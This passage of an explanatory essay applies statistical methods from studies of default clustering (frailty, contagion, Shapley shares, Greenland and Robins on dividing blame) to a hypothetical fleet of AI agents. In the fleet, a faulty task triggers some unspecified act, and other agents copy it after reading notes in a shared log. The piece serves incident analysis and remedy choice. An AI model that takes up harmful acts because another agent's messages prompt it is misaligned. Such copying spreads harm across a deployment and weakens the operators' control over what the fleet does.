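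For agents, a hidden factor might be an unrecorded version change or a server fault that makes tasks impossible. But a statistical model that includes frailty but not contagion may attribute contagion to frailty, because it infers the hidden factor from the clustering that observable conditions don't explain.

Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, therefore included all three explanations. They rejected the hypothesis that observed and hidden common factors were enough to explain the clustering, and found strong evidence that one firm's default directly affected the health of others. Once the model included contagion, the remaining clustering was insignificant. This is better evidence of contagion than the 2007 test because it allows for a hidden factor. But every such model must assume how a hidden factor can change, and a factor that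 changed differently could be mistaken for contagion.

Dividing the clustering between frailty and contagion is harder than showing that both exist. *Financial Mathematics ’08* (2009), a conference report, describes an earlier analysis by Giesecke and Azizpour of defaults from 1970 to 2006, in which the two contributed about equally to feedback from defaults. Feedback here means the rise in other firms' estimated risk after a default, so the result doesn't mean that contagion caused half of all defaults. Part of that rise only reflects new information. Enron's collapse, for example, exposed bad accounting and gave observers reason to think other firms were weaker than they looked, even if it had done those firms no harm.

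Schwenkler (2021) noted in *Discussion of "Exploring the sources of loan default clustering"* that economists have begun to interpret frailty, a hidden common factor, as a form of contagion through information. Investors who see one firm fail may become reluctant to lend to similar firms, which puts those firms in more danger. The boundary between frailty and contagion therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts as a channel of contagion.

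Schwenkler also found that statistical models without frailty tended to understate the risk, and that those without contagion gave forecasts that were too widely spread. An operator deciding how many backups to keep might therefore care about both frailty and contagion, even if nobody asks for percentages. But neither kind of model could estimate how much a trait common to every firm contributed throughout the period. To measure the contribution of the weights, an operator would have to run another AI model.

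### Which number to report

Most practical questions have a suitable number, and it is seldom a share of 100%.

| Question | Answer for the fleet |
|---|---|
| How many acts came from agents that had taken up another's act? | 80 |
| How many would closing the channel have prevented? | 80 |
| How many would correcting the task have prevented? | 98.9 |
| After correcting the task, how many more would closing the channel prevent? | 0.1 |
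| How many would a model that never acts have prevented? | 100 |
| How many would one such copy have prevented, placed at random? | 0.5 |

A company choosing between remedies should consider the removal figures in the order it would apply the remedies. If it can correct the faulty task for good, also closing the channel achieves almost nothing. If it expects other impossible tasks but can't predict which, closing the channel would reduce each such cluster from 100 acts to 20. The figure for the weights depends on the replacement model. A model half as likely as the original to act in any given situation would produce 10 seeds and a reproduction number of 0.4, leaving about 17 acts.

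The investigator should report any of these figures together with the interaction, meaning the 79.9 acts that needed both the trigger and the channel. Otherwise, a reader who sees 80% for the channel may assume that the trigger accounts for the other 20%. If a form accepts only shares that add up to 100%, the Shapley values are a reasonable choice, provided the report lists the factors and explains that the channel's share ranges from 27% to 80% under other methods.

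The estimates also need an uncertainty range. If an investigator has no ancestry records and estimates the 0.40 chance of following a message from 100 test runs, the true chance could easily be between 0.30 and 0.50. With two readers per message, the channel's attributable fraction could be from about 60% to almost 100%. A thousand runs would narrow that to about 74–86%. The method of calculation also matters a little, since allowing for readers that have already acted reduces the expected total from 100 to about 83 and the channel's fraction from 80% to 76%.

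These numbers don't measure blame. Greenland and Robins considered how to divide compensation when two parties are responsible for different exposures. Each party could pay for the cases that needed only its own exposure, and the two could split the cost of the cases that needed both. In the fleet, the team that sent the faulty task would be responsible for 19 acts plus a proportion P of the 79.9 that needed both causes, and the team that ran the log would be responsible for 0.1 plus the rest. If P is one half, the shares are 59 and 40, which are the Shapley values. They are 19 and 80 if P is zero, and 98.9 and 0.1 if P is one.

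The facts about the fleet are the same for every value of P, and Greenland and Robins call choosing P "a legal rather than a scientific problem". They note that courts at the time usually made the party responsible for asbestos pay in full when a victim had also smoked, although both exposures may have been necessary. For agents, the choice would depend on things the calculation leaves out, such as what each team knew and what it had a duty to check. The percentages would be the same even if the log team had ignored two earlier warnings about harmful notes.
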